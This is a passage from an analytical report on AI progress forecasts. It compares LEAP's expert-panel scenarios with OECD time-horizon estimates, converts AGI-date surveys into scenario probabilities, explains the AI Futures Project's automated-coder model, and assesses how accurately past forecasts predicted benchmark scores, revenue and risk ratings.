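Bouchard originally objected that LEAP's lowest scenario already required large gains. Someone who expected AI to stay at its 2025 level had to choose "slow", which Bouchard called "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". Seeing only ambitious scenarios might also have led participants to expect more progress. In an earlier survey by the same institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events for comparison.

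Murphy replied that "best matching" covers any outcome below the slow scenario, and that adding scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey. He said the question was meant for the middle of the range, and that some participants thought the slow scenario had already happened. The original report described the slow scenario as a plateau near current levels with few improvements, which is hard to reconcile with the scenario's inclusion of robots that load dishwashers.

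The two sides could disagree so much because the slow scenario covers very different rates of progress. For software, we can compare it with the OECD's scenarios by converting each into a 50% time horizon. Handling half of all eight-hour jobs corresponds to a horizon of 8 hours. The moderate scenario covers "almost all" jobs of up to five days. If that means handling 95% of 40-hour jobs, METR's curve gives a horizon 19 times as long as the job, or 760 hours.

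| Scenario for 2030 | 50% time horizon for software |
|---|---|
| OECD, Progress Stalls | 4.6 hours |
| LEAP, slow | 8 hours |
| OECD, Progress Slows | 58 hours |
| OECD, Progress Continues | 585 hours |
| LEAP, moderate | About 760 hours |

This conversion is rough, partly because freelance jobs are messier than METR's tasks. Still, it puts LEAP's slow scenario less than one doubling above the OECD's stall, so the slow scenario was close to a plateau for software.

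The slow scenario was more ambitious for robots. LEAP's version requires only a slow robot that works in some homes and sometimes needs help. Bouchard noted that forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a reliable, general household robot until mid-2032. That is a higher bar, so the comparison overstates the problem, but it still shows that someone could reasonably have expected less than "slow" progress in robotics and more than "slow" progress in programming.

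Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, argued that participants would have given the slow scenario more than 28% if they had seen it as a very high bar. Bouchard answered that nobody can detect the effect of a question's wording from a single version of it. She is right, but other questions in the survey provide a partial check. One asked about the best AI score on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, which was then 19%. The median expert gave about a 75% chance that the score would reach at least 52% by 2030. That question described no scenarios, so the list of options doesn't seem to be the only reason experts thought stagnation was unlikely, at least in mathematics.

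If we treat the answers as probabilities, the probability given to "slow" is an upper limit for stagnation, since a standstill would have to fall under "slow". That limit is 28% for LEAP's experts, 39% for the economists and 45% for the second survey's superforecasters. The probability of stagnation itself should be well below these figures, because they also cover slow gains.

### How much of "slow" has already happened?

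By late 2026, AI had met or passed parts of the slow scenario, with four years to spare.

| Part of the slow scenario | Evidence from 2026 | Already met? |
|---|---|---|
| Half of eight-hour software jobs | With a 16-hour horizon, METR's curve gives about 67% success on eight-hour tasks | Yes on METR's tasks, but uncertain for paid work |
| Clear one-hour tasks, as well as a good assistant | The same curve gives 94% success at one hour, but all six models that Epoch AI tried on its own office work fell short of its standard for staff | Partly |
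| Rarely solves hard research problems | Mathematicians credited AI with a substantial contribution to 6% of new preprints | Passed in mathematics |
| Household robots that make coffee and load dishwashers | Claude Fable 5.2 beat most specialised systems on a simulated two-armed robot | Not shown in real homes |

The evidence is strongest for software. The creative conditions are harder to check, because whether a song is as good as a record label's depends on who listens and which songs they compare. Even in 2025, one LEAP participant thought the moderate scenario could be achieved by combining existing technologies properly, except perhaps for the robots. Future panellists may disagree just as much about which scenario matches their world, which would affect the vote that participants were trying to predict.

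### From three scenarios to four

We can match the surveys' scenarios to the four used here only loosely.

| Scenario used here | Likely choice of a panel in 2030 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | Slow | "Slow" also covers real progress |
| Slow gains | Slow or moderate | Depends on the starting rate, and on robots |
| Exponential | Moderate or rapid | A four-month doubling time would go far beyond "moderate" in software |
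| AGI | Rapid, or moderate under an easier definition | "Rapid" requires robots and exceptional creative work |

The OECD's slowing path lies between LEAP's slow and moderate scenarios, so a panel that expected it might choose either. Its 58-hour horizon is about three doublings above "slow" and nearly four below "moderate". But if "almost all" jobs means 80% rather than 95%, the moderate scenario needs a horizon of only 160 hours, and the path is closer to "moderate". The probability given to "slow" therefore can't be treated as the combined probability of stagnation and slow gains.

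The exponential scenario has a similar problem. If the horizon doubles every seven months, software progress would roughly match the moderate scenario. Doubling every four months would bring the horizon to about 37,000 hours by mid-2030, which a panel would probably call rapid progress in software, even if AI still couldn't learn a job or repair a sink.

The probability a panel gives to "rapid" is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the probability of AGI by 2030. A system could meet Genewein and colleagues' median-person definition of AGI and still write dull novels and have no body, and a panel could reasonably call that moderate progress. A panel could also choose "rapid" while AI still lagged behind people in some professions, because "rapid" only has to be the best match of the three scenarios.

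The OECD's interviews did include a stall among the possible outcomes. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine experts, who mostly expected Progress Slows or Progress Continues by 2030, though they considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. The experts gave no probabilities, and nine people are a very small sample, but their answers suggest that experts tend to favour the middle scenarios even when stagnation is an option.

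### Later waves

LEAP has since used its scenarios mainly as conditions for other forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that in the May and June 2026 wave, the median expert gave a 0.08% chance of an AI-related global catastrophe by 2030 if progress was slow and a 1% chance if it was rapid. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the next wave, which used the same method for subjects such as life expectancy. These conditional forecasts show how much participants think the speed of progress matters, but not how likely they think each speed is.

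The April and May 2026 survey wave came closer to updating the original question. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), participants estimated when the rapid scenario would arrive and when AGI would. They also repeated a 2025 forecast of AI's impact on society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, 8 of the century and 9 of the millennium. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

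This scale measures impact, which could rise through wider use of existing AI, so the change doesn't show how participants would now divide their probability between the scenarios. But it suggests that the 2025 figures for rapid progress are, if anything, lower than the panel would give today. The institute also acknowledged in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that the median expert seemed to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

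## What do forecasts of AGI dates imply for the scenarios?

We can convert a forecast of when AGI will arrive into a probability for the AGI scenario by choosing an end date. Someone who thinks AGI has an even chance of arriving by 2040 gives the AGI scenario 50% for a period ending in 2040, and less for one ending in 2030. Dividing the remaining probability among stagnation, slow gains and exponential growth requires a separate forecast of how fast AI will improve.

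### From a date to a probability

In LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It then asked when this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance, with quartiles of 2039, 2050 and 2065 for the date. Multiplying the 80% by the conditional chance that this happens by a given end date gives the AGI scenario's probability for that date.

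| End of period | Chance of AGI by then, if it comes before 2100 | AGI scenario | Other three scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% | 80% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% | 40% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% | 20% |

The experts' forecasts therefore imply an even chance of AGI by about 2057, rather than by 2050. The overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, and we estimate that date by drawing a straight line between the quartiles.

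Multiplying medians gives only an approximate result, because the person with the middle answer to one question may not have the middle answer to the other. Suppose three experts give AGI a 50%, 80% and 99% chance of arriving before 2100, and a 20%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving by 2050 if it arrives at all. If both lists give the experts in the same order, the median probability of AGI by 2050 is 40%. If the orders differ, the median can be as low as 25% or as high as almost 50%. The people most confident that AGI will come probably also expect it soonest, in which case 40% is about right.

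Unlike the 2025 question that titotal criticised, the LEAP question asked for the probability of an event, but that event is still a panel voting that AGI exists. The system must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A company could have AGI internally years before the system met these conditions.

We have to estimate the probability for 2030 because the published quartiles all fall later. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts first fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. Epoch AI used a gamma distribution to fill gaps in older forecasts, but warned that it would misrepresent the respondents' beliefs in some important ways. Fitting a gamma distribution to LEAP's quartiles gives AGI about a 4% chance by the end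 of 2030, while a lognormal curve gives about 1% and a straight line from the survey date to 2039 gives 7%. The median expert's probability of AGI by 2030, on LEAP's demanding definition, is therefore in single digits, but the exact figure depends mostly on the choice of curve.

On average, the panel's experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture has, well above the 20% for AGI by 2039. A few very high answers could have raised the average, and some experts may expect such an impact from systems that don't meet LEAP's definition of AGI.

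### Dividing the rest

The same survey also covered the rate of progress. In April, the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and gave an even chance of 8 hours by 2030. The first forecast implies a doubling in about seven months, but the second implies that the next doubling will take between two and a half and just over three years, which is a slow-gains forecast for software. The median superforecaster expected 8 hours sooner, by 2028, and the median member of the public expected it later, by 2037.

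METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, while the survey was still open. The 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, somewhat below the 4 hours Naam gives but already close to the forecasts for December. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would pass 8 hours in late October 2026. The probability that the experts' forecasts implied for slow gains may therefore have been out of date within weeks.

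We also can't apply someone's overall views on the rate of progress unchanged to the cases where AGI hasn't arrived. Faster progress makes AGI more likely, so progress was slow in most of those cases. The table illustrates this with invented numbers that give the same 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

| Path of progress | Probability of the path | Chance of AGI by 2050 on that path | Goes to the AGI scenario | Stays in its own scenario |
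|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 40% | 80% | 32% | 8% |
| Slow gains | 50% | 16% | 8% | 42% |
| Stagnation | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Total | 100% | | 40% | 60% |

This forecaster started with 40% on exponential progress but ends with 8% on the exponential scenario. The drop would be much smaller for 2030, because far fewer doublings could happen by then.

### Forecasts since 2012

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 that people still use for comparison. They asked when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The 170 people who replied, out of 549 invited, gave median dates of 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The mean date for 50% was later, at 2081, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers raised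 it. The medians and means exclude anyone who ticked "never". Twenty-eight people did so for the 90% date, and counting them would probably move that median beyond 2075.

AI Impacts ran a larger survey of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. It asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* put a 50% chance of this 37 years away. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) found that the 2023 survey brought that date forward 13 years to 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027. The combined forecast therefore left half of the probability after 2047, although Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* reported that the 2023 survey, of 2,778 scientists, suggested AGI by 2040 at the latest.

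*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debated in teams and won prizes for good reasoning. One question resembled Metaculus's stronger one, but required the system to be able to learn an old video game instead of assembling a model car. The median superforecaster expected such a system by 2060, and the median expert by 2046.

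Forecasters on Metaculus were already expecting AGI much sooner. In October 2022 their median was 2028 for the weak question and 2040 for the stronger one, although the stronger question's criteria are harder to meet than the tournament's. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), a personal web page, gives medians of February 2028 and July 2033 for early 2026. In July 2026, Metaculus's list showed August 2028 and October 2032. The median for the stronger question has therefore moved nearly eight years closer since 2022, while the median for the weak one has stayed in 2028 and slipped by six months this year. AI didn't get worse in that time, so the delay may reflect doubts about when someone will run one system through all four tests.

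*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) found that the individual forecasters it tracked mostly moved their AGI dates earlier in 2023 and 2024 and later in 2025. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts a narrower milestone called the automated coder. An AI company has reached this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again and added a third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, who gave the milestone a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

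Leaders of AI companies give the earliest dates. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues noted that some of these leaders expected AGI within one to four years, and Live Science reports that Amodei believes it could come as soon as 2026. "As soon as" gives the earliest plausible date, and a person could say it about an event they considered 5% likely. Without a stated probability, such statements can't be used to assign probabilities to the scenarios.

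The last column of the table uses the dates each group gave to limit its probability for the end of 2030.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Asked | People | Date of 50% chance | Chance by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | AI that does most professions as well as a typical person | 2012–13 | 170 | 2040 | 10–50% |
| AI Impacts, tasks | AI that does every task better and more cheaply | 2023 | 2,778, with the next row | 2047 | 10–50% |
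| AI Impacts, occupations | Every occupation fully automatable | 2023 | See above | 2116 | Under 10% |
| XPT superforecasters | One system that passes four tests, no robot | 2022 | 32–34 | 2060 | Under 5% |
| XPT experts | Same | 2022 | 23–24 | 2046 | 5–50% |
| Metaculus, weak | One system that passes four tests, no robot | July 2026 | About 1,800 | August 2028 | Over 50% |
| Metaculus, stronger | One system that passes four harder tests, with a robot | July 2026 | About 1,900 | October 2032 | Under 50% |
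| LEAP experts | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | April–May 2026 | Panel launched with 339 | About 2057 | About 1–7% |
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | April 2026 | 1 | Mid-2028 | Over 50% |
| Lifland | Automated coder | April 2026 | 1 | Mid-2030 | Over 50% |
| Halstead | Automated coder | August 2026 | 1 | Before 2030 | 60–80% |
| Company leaders | Varies | Early 2026 | Several | None given | None given |

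The three AI Futures rows are for an automated coder, which is not AGI. They give an upper limit on the AGI scenario's probability, since any system that can do nearly all cognitive work can also write software.

### How the AI Futures model works

The AI Futures Project's model projects effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, and estimates how much of it an automated coder would need. In the model, effective compute grows faster as AI takes over more research. The original version estimated the compute requirement by extending METR's time horizon trend until it reached a length that seemed sufficient for an automated coder.

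The most influential assumption in that version was whether each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the last. As a simplified example, suppose an automated coder needs an 80% horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. Reaching that from 3.1 hours in May 2026 takes 9.3 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours in June 2029. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, it gets there in June 2028, and with 20% less, in late 2027. Requiring a horizon of three working years instead of one, as Kokotajlo did until this spring, would add six months to the forecast if doubling times are constant, but only two months if they shrink by 10%.

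Forecasters disagree strongly about this acceleration, and nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The August version therefore adds two other methods. One extrapolates the relationship between a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the leading developer's revenue, which has risen tenfold for every 15-point increase in the score. The other, which the group trusts most, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

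A simple version of the uplift method assumes that the gain from AI, which is the uplift minus 1, doubles at a constant rate. If u is today's uplift, U is the uplift an automated coder would provide and d is the doubling time, the wait is

t = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's estimates are 2 for u, 20 for U and five months for d. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings of five months each, or 21 months. The table shows the effect of changing one estimate at a time.

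| Assumption | Wait from August 2026 | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift of 32 needed, not 20 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months, not 5 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift is 4 today, not 2 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Uplift is 1.04 today, not 2 | 44 months | April 2030 |

In this version, today's uplift matters most, and researchers could in principle measure it now. Anthropic's staff survey in April found an average uplift of 4, while the bottom of the range in a METR study was 1.04. METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The two estimates lead to dates more than two and a half years apart.

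Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. I give this agreement less weight because he chose the inputs for all three. The project acknowledges that its forecasters may have subconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

The forecasters also use their judgement to adjust the results. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and reduced both figures, partly to allow for unknown problems.

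### Why the dates are decades apart

Different definitions of AGI explain a lot of the spread. The 2022 tournament shows this best because the same people answered several versions of the question. The median superforecaster gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare that AGI existed by 2050, and 75% by 2100. Linear interpolation gives about 42% by 2070. But in a survey shortly afterwards, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. That survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023, so many people probably answered after ChatGPT's release, which might have been expected to raise the figure.

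Wording can affect forecasts even when two definitions describe almost the same thing. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines could do every task and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that people asked about occupations again gave much later dates, with a gap of 69 years. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to deployment, but AI Impacts defined full automation as the point when machines "could be built" to do any occupation better and more cheaply, so both questions concern capability. If machines could do every task, they could presumably do every occupation soon afterwards. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from what the words bring to mind, since people may think of test questions when asked about tasks but of a nurse or a plumber when asked about occupations.

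AI Impacts also asked some people for the year by which AGI would reach a given probability, and others for the probability of AGI by a given year. A consistent forecaster would give the same curve either way, but according to Sarma and colleagues, framing can shift the date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition of AGI stays the same. After the tournament, 61% of experts agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, but only 36% gave it at least a 50% chance by 2070.

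Forecasts also depend on who is asked, though less predictably. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median was 2040 among people who had attended conferences on AGI and 2050 among the most-cited AI researchers. The conference group supplied 72 of the 170 replies, which helps explain why the overall median was also 2040. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at frontier AI companies. Company staff see unreleased models, but they may also have joined because they already expected rapid progress.

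In 2022, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did. In LEAP's 2026 survey, their conditional median for AGI was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. The two surveys used different questions and panels, so they don't show how far any individual moved, but it's no longer safe to assume that superforecasters expect AGI later than experts do.

These groups also influence one another. Teams in the 2022 tournament cited other people's forecasts and the recent shift in those forecasts toward earlier dates, and Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months partly reflects his colleagues' opinions. Agreement between forecasters is therefore weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

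Many forecasts assume that nothing interferes with AI progress. Müller and Bostrom asked people to assume no major disruption to science, and AI Impacts did much the same. Since August, the AI Futures Project has explicitly forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it. To use such a forecast as the probability of a scenario, we have to allow for the chance of a slowdown. If Halstead's 60% for an automated coder by January 2030 assumes no slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule one out by then, the overall probability is 0.7 × 60%, or 42%. The six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November would hardly change this result, but a pause of several years, like the one Lifland thinks is needed, could remove most of the probability before 2030.

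## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Since 2021, most groups of forecasters have underestimated how fast AI benchmark scores would rise. *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of very rapid progress, instead predicted faster progress than has occurred. Few forecasts can be checked yet, and nearly all of those that can were made no more than three years ahead, so they are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts for 2030 or 2050 will be.

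### Scores that rose faster than expected

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on two benchmarks, MATH (a set of competition mathematics problems) and MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects). Both scores rose much faster than the forecasters expected. When Steinhardt held a follow-up contest for 2023, they guessed too low again.

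Accounts differ on who did worst. Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters on the platform Hypermind were furthest off, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself did best. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. The contests are therefore better evidence that people underestimated progress than that any one group is more reliable.

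The XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament, allows a more direct comparison. Its 169 participants answered 172 questions, and 38 of them had resolved by mid-2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to four AI results that later happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
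|---|---|---|
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' probabilities implied that about one of these four results would happen, and the superforecasters' implied that most likely none would. If the four were independent, the chance of all of them happening would be about 1 in 500 by the experts' probabilities and 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. They weren't independent, because language models that improved faster than expected would raise all four at once, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

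The participants were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters. Their better result on AI may therefore reflect optimism about their own field rather than better judgement.

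Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. Both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat extending the trend.

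This mildly supports starting an AI forecast from the recent trend, but it doesn't support predicting stagnation. Scores on the AI benchmarks rose even more than people expected, so a forecast of no change would have done very badly.

### The expert panel's first results

LEAP's experts have also guessed too low on one benchmark question, and may have done so on a second. In late 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. Citing this result, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress and that the question would resolve at 33% or higher.

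A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. With so few problems, luck matters a lot. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time. The question also counts the best score by any model, so a lucky run by any one model raises the result. The experts' forecast was probably too low, but 15 problems are too few to tell by how much.

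Forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon for the end of 2026 also look too low. The Forecasting Research Institute reported median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. METR's result in May was already above the public's figure and within 10% of the experts'. METR's margins of error are much wider than 10%, so the exact gap means little, but most of the growth the experts expected by December had happened by May.

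### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. AI Digest, a website about AI, surveyed 421 people, most of whom it recruited through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, an unusually bullish view. Epoch AI compared the group's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The starting scores in the table include OpenAI's o3 where it had set a new record. The last column divides the expected gain by the actual gain, so a figure above 100% means forecasters expected too much progress.

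| Benchmark | Start | Forecast | Result | Expected gain / actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |

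The biggest underestimate was for Cybench. Some forecasters didn't extrapolate earlier scores, and many thought that companies would avoid publicising how well their models could hack. The miss is smaller when measured in time. If the score rose evenly through the year, it passed the forecast of 62% in late July, about five months early.

Forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, with a median forecast of 88%. They argued that programming suits reasoning models, that companies optimise their models for this benchmark, and that scores tend to rise quickly once they start to climb. Epoch thinks these arguments were broadly right and finds the shortfall slightly puzzling. But the median forecast was very ambitious, since all the models Epoch had tested had solved only 87% of the problems between them.

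The release of o3 turned forecasters' underestimates of AI performance on FrontierMath into overestimates. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the release and about 10% above it afterwards. These forecasters could therefore have seemed too pessimistic or too optimistic about AI progress, depending on the week they answered.

Participants' uncertainty was about right for benchmarks. Some gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer, and on each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of those ranges did. The ranges came from many people but covered only a few questions, so the match could partly be luck.

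### How AI 2027 compared with events

*AI 2027*, released by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI automates programming and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing. The group also included specific details that were individually unlikely, because it thought working them through was useful.

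In early 2026, the group graded its own predictions for 2025 by estimating how fast events had moved compared with the story. A score of 100% means events moved on schedule, and 50% means they moved half as fast. For example, in the story, the leading company's valuation reached $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October, six months after publication, so its valuation grew at roughly a third of the predicted pace.

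AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure is an average across categories such as compute and revenue. Averaging across individual predictions gives 75%, and the median prediction scores 84%. The results differ because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which was mostly on schedule. The group prefers the 65% figure because it is less sure about what a given amount of compute will achieve than about how much compute there will be. That reason is sensible, but the group was grading its own predictions.

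| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| METR's 80% time horizon, against the original graph | 100% pace | 66% pace |
| The same, against the group's model | 100% pace | 104% pace |

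The two time horizon scores differ because the group's first published graph contained an error. The central path in the group's model reached the same dates but rose more slowly at first than the graph showed, and the measured horizon has kept up with that path.

*AI 2027*'s forecast of how much AI speeds up AI research scored lowest, at 17%. One of the graders said in an exchange at Second Thoughts that the low score came mostly from a revised estimate of the starting point. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it had set its estimate for early 2025 too high because, when it wrote *AI 2027*, METR had not yet published a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. The 65% may therefore understate how fast AI's contribution to research was growing.

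These scores imply new dates for the story's rapid takeoff, which begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At 65% of the story's pace, those become 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from December 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from August 2027 to December 2028. The group also expects compute and research staff to grow more slowly in future. When it allowed for that at the 65% pace, it got a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030. By the group's own measures, a scenario that many people considered far-fetched was therefore running at most about two and a half years late. That holds only if the later stages follow from the earlier ones as the story assumes, which none of the 2025 predictions tested.

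Other bullish predictions failed. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025 was mostly false. AI researcher Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a famous set of open problems in mathematics, but none did. Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is nearly due, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave it about a 6% chance of coming true.

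### Revenue, misuse and public opinion

Forecasts of AI's effects have sometimes been too low, as benchmark forecasts have. AI Digest's participants expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% confidence ranges contained the answer.

An outdated starting figure explains roughly 40% of the shortfall in the median forecast. The survey gave a total of $4.7 billion, based partly on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the right starting point. The rest of the shortfall came from actual growth of about 4.8 times in a year, which few even in this bullish group had expected.

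But the forecasters overestimated public concern. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. Some had expected job losses and worries about safety to make many more people concerned.

Forecasts of dangerous abilities were too low in one important case. Participants gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high during 2025, which it did. Many had doubted that a model could meaningfully help someone with only basic training. Participants gave 60% and 65% chances to smaller increases in the cybersecurity and autonomy ratings, and both happened.

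Predictions of misuse have also been too high. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a scenario of the next five years that got a good deal right but predicted a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The same scenario predicted that AI would first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, three years later than it did.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, has suggested that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch thinks the 2025 results largely support this, with revenue as a possible exception. That exception is important because revenue is the survey's most direct evidence that customers find AI useful, although companies can pay for tools before they know whether the tools help. Not all revenue forecasts have been too low, however. *Situational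 Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades another well-known forecast of AGI by 2027, found that AI companies' revenue in spring 2026 was well below the forecast's figure of about $100 billion a year.

### What a track record can show

The many forecasts of scores on MATH, MMLU, FrontierMath and programming amount to a smaller number of independent tests, because the same advances in language models drove most of the scores. A group that underestimated reasoning training would have been wrong about all of them, and one that expected it by luck would have looked skilled.

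People also choose forecasting questions partly because the answers can be graded. That favours mathematics and programming, where AI has improved fastest, over judgement or the ability to learn a job. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* made a similar point about alignment, where nobody can yet grade a claim that a model "was aligned". If AI is improving more slowly at work that is hard to grade, forecasters' record on benchmarks will exaggerate how often they underestimate AI progress.

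It is also easier to underestimate a record score than to overestimate it. A record can't fall, so a forecast of little change can only be too low. Scores often rise quickly in the middle of a benchmark's range, so a forecast that gets the timing wrong by a few months can miss the score by 20 points.

Even perfect benchmark forecasts wouldn't settle when AGI will arrive. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away. He and Lifland could expect the same scores next year and still disagree, because Erdil thinks benchmarks are a poorer guide to AGI than Lifland does. Among AI Digest's participants, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. Their predictions were slightly less accurate than the others', but the difference could easily be chance.

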